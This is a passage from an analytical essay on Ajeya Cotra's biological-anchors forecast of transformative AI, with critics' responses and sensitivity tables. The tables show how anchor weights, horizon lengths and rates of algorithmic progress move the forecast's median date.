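Cotra and Kokotajlo later discussed their forecasts with Ege Erdil in a written dialogue, *AI Timelines*. According to its introduction, Cotra and Kokotajlo both used a compute-based model in the style of her report and Davidson's, but still disagreed about the date. Sharing a model made it easier for them to find the source of the disagreement. It couldn't show that compute was the right thing to model, so improving the model does little for someone who rejects that premise, as Yudkowsky did.

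The structure's usefulness also doesn't justify publishing a median. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* described a report he wrote in 2015 on the future market for carbon fibre in cars. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than a thousand, so he left out the estimate, explained why, and drew a flowchart of what might happen and how to respond. He thought the anchors had some value as a private exercise, but that publishing a number with so many caveats was a mistake. Cotra's defenders can reply that Kokotajlo needed numbers to discover which disagreement mattered most. That supports publishing the spreadsheet more than it supports putting the 2050 median at the top of the report.

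### Whether earlier forecasts from the brain failed

Karnofsky also defended the earlier brain-based forecasts that Yudkowsky had cited against Cotra, especially Hans Moravec's. He read Moravec's 1988 forecast as predicting that AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020. If it instead arrived around 2060, Karnofsky's own median, Moravec would have been at least 40 years too early. Karnofsky still considered the forecast much better than what most people would have said in 1988, which was that such AI was too remote to think about. If TAI arrived between 2025 and 2040, as Yudkowsky seemed to expect, Moravec would have been off by 5 to 30 years.

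Karnofsky therefore didn't mind that Cotra's date, like many earlier ones, was "a few decades" away. He thought that had been a good forecast throughout the previous few decades. He also denied that her method automatically produced a 30-year wait. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew several people who had read the same report and settled on 15 years or less.

This answers the charge that the earlier forecasts were worthless, but it doesn't show that counting the brain's operations made them good. Moravec could have reached a similar date by guessing. Karnofsky acknowledged that none of these points showed that Cotra's report was correct. The range of medians among its readers can also count against the report, because a method compatible with both 15 years and 40 gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

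Karnofsky replied more directly to Yudkowsky's comparison with the brain's 20 watts. He said he would take a forecast based on power use seriously if AI reliably improved as it used more power, if systems had shown insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses, and if no better measure were available. He thought computation met similar conditions, since AI performance improved with compute and models had begun to succeed at vision and speech as their compute came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's.

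In Yudkowsky's 2025 thread, another defender called the method the worst way to predict timelines "except all those other approaches that have been tried". The defender was most worried by the assumption that human technology lags behind nature by a similar factor in different fields, which rested on an eight-page document. They suggested choosing the measurements in advance, comparing many more technologies, and repeating the exercise for 1950 and 2000 to see whether the gap had closed at similar rates. A critic replied that a weak argument should move people only a little, even if it is the best one available. The defender thought a weak argument could move people a lot if they had started with almost nothing to go on, as most people thinking about AI timelines in 2020 had.

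## How far the median moves when weights and horizons change

Cotra's anchor weights happen to put equal probability on either side of the medium-horizon network, which has 30%. The three anchors that need less compute (lifetime, short-horizon and genome) total 35%, and the long-horizon network, evolution and "none of these" total the other 35%. If the anchors' ranges didn't overlap, the median requirement would therefore be the medium-horizon network's own median, about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

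The anchors' ranges overlap, which raises the combined median to about 10³⁵ FLOP. The genome anchor's median is less than two orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon network's, so a good part of its probability lies above 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, as does all of the probability assigned to "none of these".

Cotra doesn't mention the balance between the two sides when she explains her weights, and she got two of them by subtraction. Because of this balance, a reader can move weight from the extremes to the middle, or spread it evenly, and get almost the same median date. Moving weight from one side to the other changes the date much more.

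### Removing anchors and moving weight between them

Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. He thought Cotra's estimates would barely have changed if she had kept only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. He couldn't tell whether the method had worked as intended or she had been lucky.

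A simplified version of Cotra's model is enough to check the claim. It treats each anchor as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on the anchor's median, with a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude. It converts compute into years at her growth rates and assumes that nobody can afford more than 10⁴¹ FLOP this century. It leaves out the gradual flattening of her growth curves and the lower probability she gave to compute requirements that companies could already afford. With her weights, it gives an 11% chance that TAI is affordable by 2030, a median of 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100. Her figures were 8%, 2052 and 78%, so the simplified model is close enough for comparing different weights.

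Every row in the table keeps 10% on "none of these".

| Weights | Median | By 2030 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2050 | 11% | 21% |
| Medium-horizon network only | 2049 | 6% | 17% |
| Six anchors equally | 2049 | 15% | 25% |
| Three network anchors equally | 2050 | 9% | 20% |
| 25 points moved to the short-horizon network | 2042 | 16% | 32% |
| 25 points moved to the long-horizon network | 2057 | 4% | 10% |
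| Lifetime anchor only | 2030 | 50% | 69% |

Alexander was right about the median, since removing the other five anchors moves it by only a year. But this depends on the weights Cotra chose and wouldn't hold for lopsided weights.

In the fifth row, the short-horizon network gains the 25% that Cotra split between the long-horizon network and evolution. Anchors that require less compute than the medium-horizon network now have 60% of the weight. The median compute requirement falls by two orders of magnitude, and the date comes eight years earlier. In the sixth row, the long-horizon network gains the 25% that she split between the lifetime anchor and the short-horizon network. The date comes seven years later, and Cotra's flattening growth curves would delay it further.

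Epoch AI's summary reverses Cotra's weights for the short- and long-horizon networks. Even this small change makes the simplified model's median one or two years later. In Kokotajlo's example, the chance that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough rises from Cotra's 50% to 80%, which moves the median much further, to about 2040.

Cotra told Filan that she had tried two other sets of weights: equal weights on all the anchors, and equal weights on the three network anchors alone. Both gave a similar probability of TAI within 30 years. She said she would have been nervous if equal weights had given a very different result from her own.

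These checks were less demanding than they look, because both sets of weights also balance around the medium-horizon network. With six equal anchors, three require less compute than it and two require more, with the weight on "none of these" also falling on the higher side. With only the network anchors, there is one on each side. Cotra's checks therefore show that the median doesn't depend on the exact weights as long as they stay balanced, but they don't test what happens when someone strongly favours one side.

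Alexander's 2022 weights have the same limitation. He put 20% on each of five anchors, so 40% fell on each side of the medium-horizon network. In the simplified model, these weights alone give a median of 2047, a little earlier than Cotra's. His actual result was about 2065, so his growth assumptions must account for the whole delay.

Cotra told Filan that most of the criticism she received was about the weights, from people who thought either that the lifetime anchor would work or that anything smaller than the evolution anchor probably wouldn't. She called choosing the weights the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". Hadshar describes the model as very sensitive to changes in the distribution of training requirements. This is compatible with Alexander's claim, since the median is sensitive to shifting the distribution up or down but not to widening or narrowing it around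 the same centre.

### Changing the horizon

Alexander also argued that the differences between horizons matter little compared with the growth rates, because developers have about twelve orders of magnitude to cross in any case. But at the rates Cotra assumed, the differences are large, because the short- and long-horizon medians are about six orders of magnitude apart, half the distance he mentions.

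The next table shows the simplified model's results for someone who is sure of one typical horizon but leaves 10% for "none of these".

| Typical horizon | Anchor's median (FLOP) | Median year | By 2030 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10³⁰ | 2035 | 32% | 53% |
| 32 seconds (short) | 3 × 10³¹ | 2039 | 21% | 40% |
| 9 hours (medium) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2049 | 6% | 17% |
| 1 year (long) | 3 × 10³⁷ | 2061 | 1% | 4% |

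Two people who agree with Cotra about everything except the horizon could therefore have medians more than 20 years apart. This difference isn't visible in her combined forecast because she spread her weight over all three bands. Alexander's point would be correct if effective compute grew much faster than Cotra expected. At one order of magnitude a year, it would cross the gap between the short- and long-horizon medians in only six years.

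An error in the size of the model has a larger effect than an equal error in the horizon. A horizon ten times longer requires ten times more training compute. But a model that performs ten times more computation per subjective second also has about ten times more parameters, so it needs about six times more data. Training compute therefore rises by a factor of about 60, or 1.8 orders of magnitude, which Cotra rounds to two.

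This helps explain why Cotra thought the brain's computing power was more important to get right than horizon length, even though she called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Her three horizon bands cover nine orders of magnitude. She told Filan that the uncertainty about the brain's computing power was a couple of orders of magnitude, which is a narrower range even when nearly doubled.

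### Cotra's conservative and aggressive settings

Cotra published conservative and aggressive versions of her forecast alongside her best guess. An AI-generated abstract of her report gives a median of 2052 with a range from 2036 to 2100. The endpoints are probably the medians of the aggressive and conservative versions, but the abstract doesn't identify them and is weak evidence.

If that reading is correct, the aggressive settings bring the date forward by 16 years and the conservative ones delay it by 48. Part of this difference would come from Cotra's caps on spending, algorithmic progress and the fall in compute prices, which make each extra order of magnitude of compute take longer to reach than the last.

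The range also wouldn't measure the effect of the anchor weights alone, since at least the conservative version changed a growth input too. Hadshar gives the conservative version's figure for the largest training run in 2025 as $300 million, compared with $1 billion in Cotra's best guess. This difference of half an order of magnitude would delay the median by about two years at most, so other inputs would have to account for nearly all of a delay to 2100.

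### Hobbhahn's alternative inputs

Marius Hobbhahn's 2022 critique gives a fuller comparison, because he published three sets of inputs next to Cotra's. One was his best guess, one was deliberately aggressive, and the third, which he called his "independent impression", allowed for things outside the model, such as wars, pandemics and economic crises.

| | Aggressive | Best guess | Independent impression | Cotra (2020) |
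|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years for the compute needed to halve | 1–1.3 | 1.3–1.6 | 1.3–1.6 | 2–3.5 |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Model's computation relative to the brain's, in OOMs | −1 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +1 |
| Lifetime | 16% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | 40% | 24% | 30% | 20% |
| Genome | 1% | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | 20% | 35% | 31% | 30% |
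| Long-horizon network | 10% | 17% | 13% | 15% |
| Evolution | 3% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% probability by | before 2025 | 2025 | 2028 | 2032 |
| Median | 2032 | 2036 | 2041 | 2052 |
| 75% probability by | 2038 | 2052 | 2058 | 2085 |

Hobbhahn's best guess moves the median from 2052 to 2036, but in the simplified model his weights alone bring it forward by only about three years. He put 35% on the anchors that require less compute than the medium-horizon network, as Cotra did. His main change was to move nearly all of the genome anchor's weight to the other two anchors in that group. He also put 30% on the high-compute side, compared with Cotra's 35%.

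His other changes had more effect. His estimate of the computation TAI would need makes the model 1.5 orders of magnitude smaller than Cotra's. Because a smaller model also needs less data, the network anchors' training requirements fall by 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 orders of magnitude. He also assumed that the compute needed would halve about every year and a half, but partly offset this by assuming that prices would fall more slowly.

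If Hobbhahn's changes are applied to the simplified model one at a time, starting with the weights, the median moves from 2050 to 2047. The smaller model then brings it to 2039, and the new growth rates bring it to 2036, which matches Hobbhahn's own result. In the reverse order, the growth rates account for about seven years, the smaller model for five and the weights for two. The contributions of the growth rates and the smaller model depend on the order because a smaller requirement leaves fewer years for faster growth to save. In both cases, the weights contribute only two or three of the 14 years. Hobbhahn didn't publish this breakdown, which is an estimate from the inputs in his table.

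His aggressive case is the one with lopsided weights, with 57% on anchors that require less compute than the medium-horizon network and only 23% on those that require more, including "none of these". The median is 2032, four years earlier than his best guess, but he also assumed an even smaller model and faster algorithmic progress. The weights account for about two of those four years. They lower the median compute requirement by roughly one order of magnitude, which developers make up in about two years at his aggressive growth rates.

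The independent impression has a later median than the best guess even though it gives more weight to anchors with lower compute requirements. Hobbhahn warned readers not to take its exact weights seriously, because he had adjusted them to represent considerations that the model leaves out. He recommended looking only at the final distribution.

He wrote that he had collected his disagreements with Cotra before he calculated a date, and that he would have argued for a later date if they had pointed that way. All but one pointed towards an earlier date. The exception was his view that chips would improve more slowly, which he withdrew in December 2023 because he had not allowed for the lower-precision arithmetic that AI chips use. By then his median was 2030 or earlier.

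### Cotra's revision in 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She ranked her reasons roughly by importance, and the top ones were new judgments about what TAI would have to do.

In 2020 Cotra had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. Two years later, she thought it would probably be enough to automate most of the work of AI researchers and engineers. The AI systems doing that work could then build the systems that automate the rest of science much sooner. For example, if human researchers would have needed ten years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times faster would reduce that to one year. A single field should be easier to automate than all of them, so Cotra lowered her estimates of both the model's size and its horizon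 length.

One reader doubted that researchers' labour was the main limit on AI progress. Even small experiments can be limited by compute, and the reader pointed out that some of the recent benchmark results that surprised Cotra came from fairly simple methods using enormous amounts of compute. If compute is the bottleneck, automating the researchers would speed up progress much less than tenfold, and a model that barely met Cotra's lower threshold might not be transformative.

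She also changed her mind about meta-learning, which had been her main reason to expect long horizons. She concluded that the first transformative models might not need this ability, though she hadn't seen much evidence that developers could now train models cheaply to master skills that take people a long time to learn. Coding models trained on short tasks, and used for work close to their training data, could greatly speed up AI research before developers build models that learn new skills efficiently.

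Cotra came to take more seriously the possibility that scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain would be enough for transformative AI, and she added a "GPT-N" anchor for the compute this would need. The short-horizon band in her original model had a median of 32 seconds, but a language model's horizon is only about one second. Lowering the horizon from 32 seconds to one reduces the compute requirement by 1.5 orders of magnitude, which brings the forecast forward by about four years for someone who previously relied on the short-horizon anchor. The new anchor allows for reinforcement learning as well as training on text prediction, as long as the reinforcement learning takes far less data.

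Her clearest new measurement was the price of compute. She had underestimated how much a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten, for three reasons that Hadshar lists:

- Nvidia's A100 chip was two to three times as powerful as the V100 that she had used as her reference.
- Large companies paid two to three times less than the rental prices in her estimate.
- Developers were using about half of their chips' theoretical capacity, up from the third she had assumed.

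Multiplying 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 gives about 9.4, or nearly one order of magnitude. Cotra applied this factor once, to her starting point, and still expected prices to halve every 2.5 years. At her original growth rates, an order of magnitude takes about 2.6 years, which is roughly a quarter of the ten-year revision.

Another measurement, DeepMind's finding that large language models need more data than Cotra had assumed, pointed towards a later date. Her method fixes the model's size and then estimates how much data it needs, so she took the finding as a reason to expect a higher compute requirement. If Jacob Hilton's estimate of a tenfold increase in compute is right, the increase roughly cancels the correction to prices for the network anchors, and most of the revision would have to come from her judgments.

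Some of her other reasons mixed observation with judgment. AI had improved faster on several benchmarks than forecasters had predicted, but her method had no rule for converting benchmark scores into years, and she was unsure how much they should change her view. Deep learning had also continued to improve with scale. She counted this as only modest evidence for an earlier date, because her forecast had already given an 80% chance that 2020 methods would work if scaled up to the long-horizon anchor's level or less. She also expected more investment and AI's own contribution to research to make algorithms and chips improve faster than her trend lines implied.

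### The early tail

Cotra told Filan that she was most confident in the median, but Open Philanthropy cared more about the chance that TAI would come soon. When Filan asked whether her checks had also given similar results for the early years, Cotra acknowledged that equal weights gave quite different probabilities for the next five and ten years.

The lifetime anchor explains most of this difference. Its median requirement of 10²⁸ FLOP becomes affordable before 2030 in Cotra's model, so about half of its weight counts towards the probability of TAI by that year. Equal weighting raises the lifetime anchor's weight from 5% to 15%. It also gives more weight to the evolution anchor, which offsets the change at the median but does not reduce the probability of TAI by 2030. Across the four balanced sets of weights in the first table, the median stays at 2049 or 2050, while the probability of TAI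 by 2030 ranges from 6% to 15%.

The 2022 revision also changed the early years the most. Cotra raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from about 15% in 2020 to 35%, which roughly triples the odds. Her probability for 2050 rose from 50% to 60%, which increases the odds by only half. Her forecast also became more concentrated, with the probability rising from 10% to 60% over 24 years instead of about 32.

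Readers questioned the shape of Cotra's new curve. She gave TAI a 10% chance of arriving by 2026, but added only five percentage points over the next four years, then 20 over the six after that. One reader thought a 10% chance by 2027 or 2028 would fit better with her other dates. Her curve also rose by almost four percentage points a year just before 2040 and by only one a year afterwards. Cotra replied that developers couldn't keep increasing their spending so quickly. If TAI hadn't arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, they would already be spending tens of billions of dollars to train models, and progress would slow as their budgets grew more slowly. The reader who had raised this agreed that a slowdown would come, but thought its date was too uncertain to justify such a sharp drop at 2040.

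Alexander noted that although Cotra had given readers tools to change her inputs, her forecast put less than 10% on TAI arriving as early as the typical forecaster had come to expect by 2026. Changing the weights but keeping her growth rates would have helped only a little. In the simplified model, putting 90% on the short-horizon anchor and leaving 10% on "none of these" gives only a 21% chance of TAI by 2030, or 32% with a one-second horizon. Getting a median of 2030 requires putting the entire 90% on the lifetime anchor, which Cotra gave 5%.

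## How far the median moves when growth rates change

Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective that Cotra's date was so late because of her growth rates, not the weights or the horizons. He mainly blamed her rate for how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training. By his account, forecasters had expected effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

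Alexander drew on John Crox's February 2025 comparison of Tom Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data. In Alexander's version, physical compute grew about 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grew about 3-fold. Cotra and Davidson had both assumed that algorithms would improve only about 1.3-fold a year.

### Checking the comparison

The 3.6 doesn't match Cotra's long-run rates. With halving times of 2.5 years, algorithms and prices each contribute a factor of 1.32 a year. Spending that doubles every two years contributes 1.41:

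1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41 = 2.5

Crox also gave about 2.5 as the growth rate in Davidson's original model. Alexander's figure of 3.6 for the forecast may cover the years before 2025, when Cotra expected spending to rise much faster than it would later. It may also be a mistake, since he gives the same number for the actual growth of physical compute alone. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall if the forecast was 3.6, and a little over half if it was 2.5.

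Epoch's growth rates alone moved the date for automating the whole economy in Davidson's model from about 2040 to late 2034. Alexander wrote that the model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers, but Crox made two changes to reach that date.

Crox also lowered the compute requirement. He judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% would take six more orders of magnitude of effective compute. Crox counted up from the 2024 systems and put the requirement for full automation at 2 × 10³² FLOP with 2022 algorithms, almost four orders of magnitude below Davidson's 10³⁶. This change alone gave a date of 2032, and both changes together gave late 2028. Crox then built three scenarios, including a central one in which growth slowed as training runs became too expensive.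 The average of their dates was 2030.

The lower requirement therefore moved the median at least as much as the faster growth did. Cotra's anchors were supposed to estimate that requirement, so Crox's result doesn't show that the growth rates were the only serious error.

### Where Cotra's rate came from

Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which found that the compute needed to match the image classifier AlexNet had fallen 44-fold. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the data than AlexNet and half as much computation per pass.

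The size of the improvement depended partly on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its designers had stopped there, the improvement would have been 30-fold.

Hernandez and Brown thought their figure probably understated progress on the most advanced systems. In machine translation, the compute needed to match an earlier model had fallen 61-fold in three years, halving every six months rather than every 16 months. Their method also measures progress only after a capability exists, so it excludes gains like AlphaGo's. They guessed that reaching AlphaGo's level by scaling up an older game-playing method might have taken 1,000 times as much compute.

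After what she called "very little research" into the trend, Cotra lowered the yearly gain from 1.7-fold to about 1.3-fold. That adjustment accounts for roughly 30% of the gap, on a log scale, between her rate and Epoch's threefold gain. The rest comes from her starting with image classifiers. If she had started with translation, her unadjusted rate would have been fourfold a year.

The study contained both rates, even if it was the only suitable one, as Alexander said in Cotra's defence. She had reason to prefer the slower rate, because three years of translation data are a weak basis for a forecast that runs to 2100. But choosing a rate was as much a personal judgment as choosing an anchor weight, and she gave no probability for it that readers could dispute.

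### Later measurements of algorithmic progress

Image classification improved faster than Cotra's source suggested. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) puts the halving time at about nine months, with a 95% range from under four months to just over two years. Its estimate also includes improvements in the software that runs networks on chips, which Hernandez and Brown left out.

Most estimates for language models are higher still. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between roughly threefold and fourfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale of capability, has a central estimate of sixfold, but its results for different model families range from no improvement to 50-fold.

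Anson Ho went further in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He added that his guess might change from day to day.

Ho had several reasons to be so unsure. Researchers often don't know how much compute a developer used, and tests become too easy before anyone can follow a trend for long. Some methods fit a line through only a few models and produce absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. One critic argued that a statistical assumption in Ho's earlier work could have made its estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

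Ho also suspected that much of the gain came from better training data. Some of that data comes from larger models, whose training compute researchers usually don't count. DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute, but only because the larger model already existed. Gains like this lower the compute needed to copy an existing capability but may do little to lower it for new capabilities, which are what matter for Cotra's forecast. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds data and model size fixed and finds a gain of only 1.6-fold a year.

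The rate of algorithmic progress also depends on how much compute is used in training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Gundlach co-wrote, compares old and new algorithms at different scales. For models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of progress might have brought only a 20-fold gain, or about 1.35-fold a year, which is almost exactly Cotra's rate. An earlier estimate for much larger models was 22,000-fold over a decade. Alexander attributed Cotra's error to matching AlexNet having become an easy task with little left to improve. This result suggests that small scale also contributed to the error.

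At the scale of 2023's largest models, 72% of the logarithmic gain came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The transformer dates from 2017 and was already included in Cotra's 2020 baseline, so an average over the whole decade may overstate how far the requirement has fallen since 2020. But the study didn't measure gains from better data or from training after the initial text-prediction stage, and many of those came later.

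### What each rate does to the median

The table changes only the yearly gain from algorithms, starting in 2020, to show how much this input affects the median. It uses the simplified version of Cotra's model that reproduced her median to within two years, and keeps her weights, her price and spending trends, and her $1 billion training run in 2025.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Basis | Median |
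|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Cotra | 2050 |
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, fixed data and size | 2042 |
| 1.7-fold | Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 2041 |
| 2.5-fold | *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | 2036 |
| 3-fold | Epoch's figure, as used by Alexander | 2034 |
| 4-fold | Hernandez and Brown, translation | 2032 |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2030 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 2028 |

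Every measured rate gives an earlier median than Cotra's rate does, and the slowest moves it eight years earlier. With the threefold gain, letting physical compute also grow at Epoch's rate until spending reaches Cotra's cap moves the median from 2034 to 2032. These results support Alexander's claim that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast close to the dates people were giving in 2026.

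But the table leaves out Cotra's ceilings on algorithmic progress, which would have prevented nearly all of this change. She assumed that better algorithms could reduce the medium-horizon network's requirement by at most three orders of magnitude. If they improved threefold a year, they would reach that limit in 2026, and all further growth would have to come from physical compute. The network's median requirement would then become affordable in about 2044. Her original rate gives almost the same date, because algorithms would have improved by nearly three orders of magnitude by then anyway. A median of 2034 requires algorithms to improve by nearly seven orders of magnitude after 2020, but her highest ceiling for any anchor was five.

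The parameter that Alexander describes as a single mistake combined two assumptions, a rate and a limit. Cotra had a study to support the rate but none to support the limit. Correcting only the rate in 2020 would still have left the median close to 2050.

### Why fast growth makes the horizon matter less

The wait for affordable compute depends on two quantities:

years to wait = orders of magnitude still needed ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

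The horizon length affects how much compute training requires, and the growth rates affect how soon that much compute becomes available. Faster growth brings that date closer and reduces the number of years that any error in the horizon length can add to the forecast.

| Growth in effective compute | Years per OOM | Years for 3 OOMs | Years for 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year (Cotra) | 2.6 | 8 | 15 |
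| 5.6-fold (Cotra, with a 3-fold gain from algorithms) | 1.3 | 4 | 8 |
| 10.7-fold (Alexander, from Epoch's data) | 1.0 | 3 | 6 |
| 4.1-fold (3-fold gain, spending at the cap) | 1.6 | 5 | 10 |

Cotra's typical medium horizon is three orders of magnitude longer than her typical short horizon. At her growth rates, moving from the short horizon to the medium one delays the forecast date by about eight years, or longer once spending reaches the cap. With growth of 10.7-fold a year, the delay is about three years.

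Cotra could therefore be right that horizon length was her largest source of uncertainty, and Alexander could also be right that it hardly affects the date. She was describing the compute requirement, which the horizon can change by nine orders of magnitude, while he was describing the date, after six years in which compute had grown much faster than she expected. For a reader in 2020 who accepted her growth rates, the horizon mattered as much as anything Alexander later corrected. In the simplified model, assuming a one-second horizon with certainty gives a median of 2035, almost the same as assuming that algorithmic efficiency triples every year.

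The horizon would again matter more if growth slowed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Cotra capped spending on a single training run at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which is now roughly $300 billion.

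A single training run takes only part of a company's budget. Crox cited an estimate that OpenAI spent $400 million on training GPT-4.5, compared with $7 billion on all its compute in 2024. If Anthropic's largest run takes a similar share and its spending keeps growing fourfold a year, that run would reach Cotra's cap around 2030. Physical compute could then grow only as fast as prices fall and the economy expands. The last row of the table shows that an extra three orders of magnitude would take five years to cover.

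A limit on spending might slow algorithmic progress as well as growth in physical compute. Multiplying 3.6 by 3 assumes that the two are independent, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that some algorithmic gains appear only as training runs get larger.

### Fixed rates and overconfidence

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn criticised Cotra's model as overconfident because it used fixed numbers for the halving times. Alexander thought probability distributions for the halving times would have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, which could have shown that algorithmic progress was a crucial input.

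Matthew Barnett had made the same criticism that February but expected the error to go the other way. The price of compute had recently been halving about every 3.5 years rather than every 2.5, and he put about an 80% chance on Cotra's hardware milestones being too optimistic. He suggested similar caution about anything that depends on hardware, possibly including algorithms. One reader replied that more uncertainty should also raise the probability of TAI by 2030, because a wider distribution has more weight at both ends.

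Slower growth can delay the median date by decades. Karnofsky pointed out that Cotra's conservative version used a 3.5-year halving time for compute prices and let hardware improve by only four more orders of magnitude. Together with other cautious assumptions, this gave about a 50% chance of TAI by 2100.

Replacing a fixed rate of algorithmic progress with a distribution need not make the forecast much less confident. Suppose Cotra had given equal probability to no algorithmic progress, her own rate, and twice her rate on a logarithmic scale. In the simplified model, the chance of TAI by 2036 would rise by only about one percentage point. The slow and fast cases nearly cancel out, and the compute requirement is already so uncertain that the extra spread has little effect.

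The median moves much earlier if the distribution includes the fastest rate that a careful reader of Cotra's main source could have chosen. With equal probability on her rate, the image-classifier rate and the translation rate, and no ceilings, the median moves from 2050 to about 2039, and the chance of TAI by 2036 rises from 21% to about 41%.

Hobbhahn was right that the fixed rates hid a large source of uncertainty, but a distribution centred on Cotra's own guess wouldn't have revealed it. Someone first had to take seriously that algorithms might be improving several times faster than she assumed. A simple sensitivity test would still have been useful, because changing the rate from 1.3 to 4 shows how much the forecast depends on it, even if you don't know which figure is right. The test would also have given Cotra a reason to spend more time on this input.

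### Whether the corrected date vindicates the model

Alexander found the episode encouraging for forecasters, because correcting one or two numbers would have turned a forecast that was 20 years too late into one that seemed prescient.

The corrected date of 2030 is weak evidence that the model's structure was right. Alexander judged the date a success because it matches "the current vibes", but that is current opinion, not an outcome. Many of the people who hold that opinion have also used compute-based models like Cotra's, so their agreement with a corrected version of hers is only partly independent evidence.

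There are also many ways to make the correction. The published estimates of algorithmic progress give medians from 2028 to 2042, even with everything else unchanged. Crox also needed a much lower compute requirement, and a threefold gain from algorithms helps only if one also removes Cotra's ceilings. Someone who knows in 2026 which date looks reasonable can find a defensible set of corrections that produces it.

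Still, the corrections aren't arbitrary, because Epoch measured the growth of physical compute and algorithms as part of its research on those trends, not to defend Cotra's forecast. Replacing a guess with a measurement is different from adjusting an anchor weight until the date looks right. Cotra's model also made it clear which quantities to measure, which an expert's unexplained guess of 2050 would not have done.

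The faster rates also make the model much easier to prove wrong. At Cotra's original rates, the long-horizon network's median requirement becomes affordable only in the late 2050s. With a threefold gain from algorithms, and physical compute growing at Epoch's rate until spending reaches her cap, that date moves to about 2036. The medium-horizon network's median becomes affordable in about 2031 under the same assumptions, and the evolution anchor's in about 2042. The simplified model then gives an 80% chance of affordable TAI by about 2042, instead of by 2100.

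## What AI progress since 2020 shows about the anchors and horizons

By late 2026, developers had trained models with far more compute than anyone had used in 2020, and with much better algorithms. An anchor loses support if developers reach its estimated compute requirement without producing TAI, and gains support if TAI arrives at about that level.

### The largest training runs and the anchors' medians

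Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use, but in December 2026 Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it released that year took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP each. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that this total includes reinforcement learning, the stage after text prediction in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds. Vladimir Nesov replied that, since Anthropic said only "most", some models may have taken more. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0, one of the company's strongest models, took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Anthropic's next large run, delayed to January 2027, would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷.

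Other developers may have used more, so 3 × 10²⁶ is only a working figure for the frontier. To compare it with Cotra's anchors, we have to ask how much compute the same result would have needed with 2020 algorithms. With a threefold gain from algorithms each year for six years, the answer is:

3 × 10²⁶ × 3⁶ = 3 × 10²⁶ × 729 ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Published rates of algorithmic progress differ so much that the answer could vary by more than five orders of magnitude.

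| Yearly gain from algorithms | Gain over six years | 2020-equivalent FLOP | Compared with the anchors' medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra) | 4.8 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | A seventh of the lifetime median |
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach) | 17 | 5 × 10²⁷ | Half the lifetime median |
| 3-fold (Epoch AI) | 729 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 20 times the lifetime median, a fiftieth of the short-horizon one |
| 6-fold (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 47,000 | 1.4 × 10³¹ | About the short-horizon median |
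| 10-fold (Ho) | 1 million | 3 × 10³² | 30 times the short-horizon median, a hundredth of the medium-horizon one |

At the threefold rate, the largest runs have passed the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ FLOP but not the short-horizon network's median of 10³¹. They are about five orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon network's median of 3 × 10³⁴. Even a run five times the working figure would reach only a tenth of the short-horizon median.

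Cotra's ceilings on algorithmic progress don't change the result for the lifetime anchor. Even with her lowest ceiling, a hundredfold gain, the run would come to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, still above the median.

Cotra's forecast of raw FLOP was slightly too high. She expected a $1 billion training run to provide 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and Nesov's guess for a leading model of 2026 is a little below that. If the guess is about right, AI advanced faster than she expected because developers got more out of their compute, not because they used more of it than she had forecast.

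### Whether any anchor has gained support

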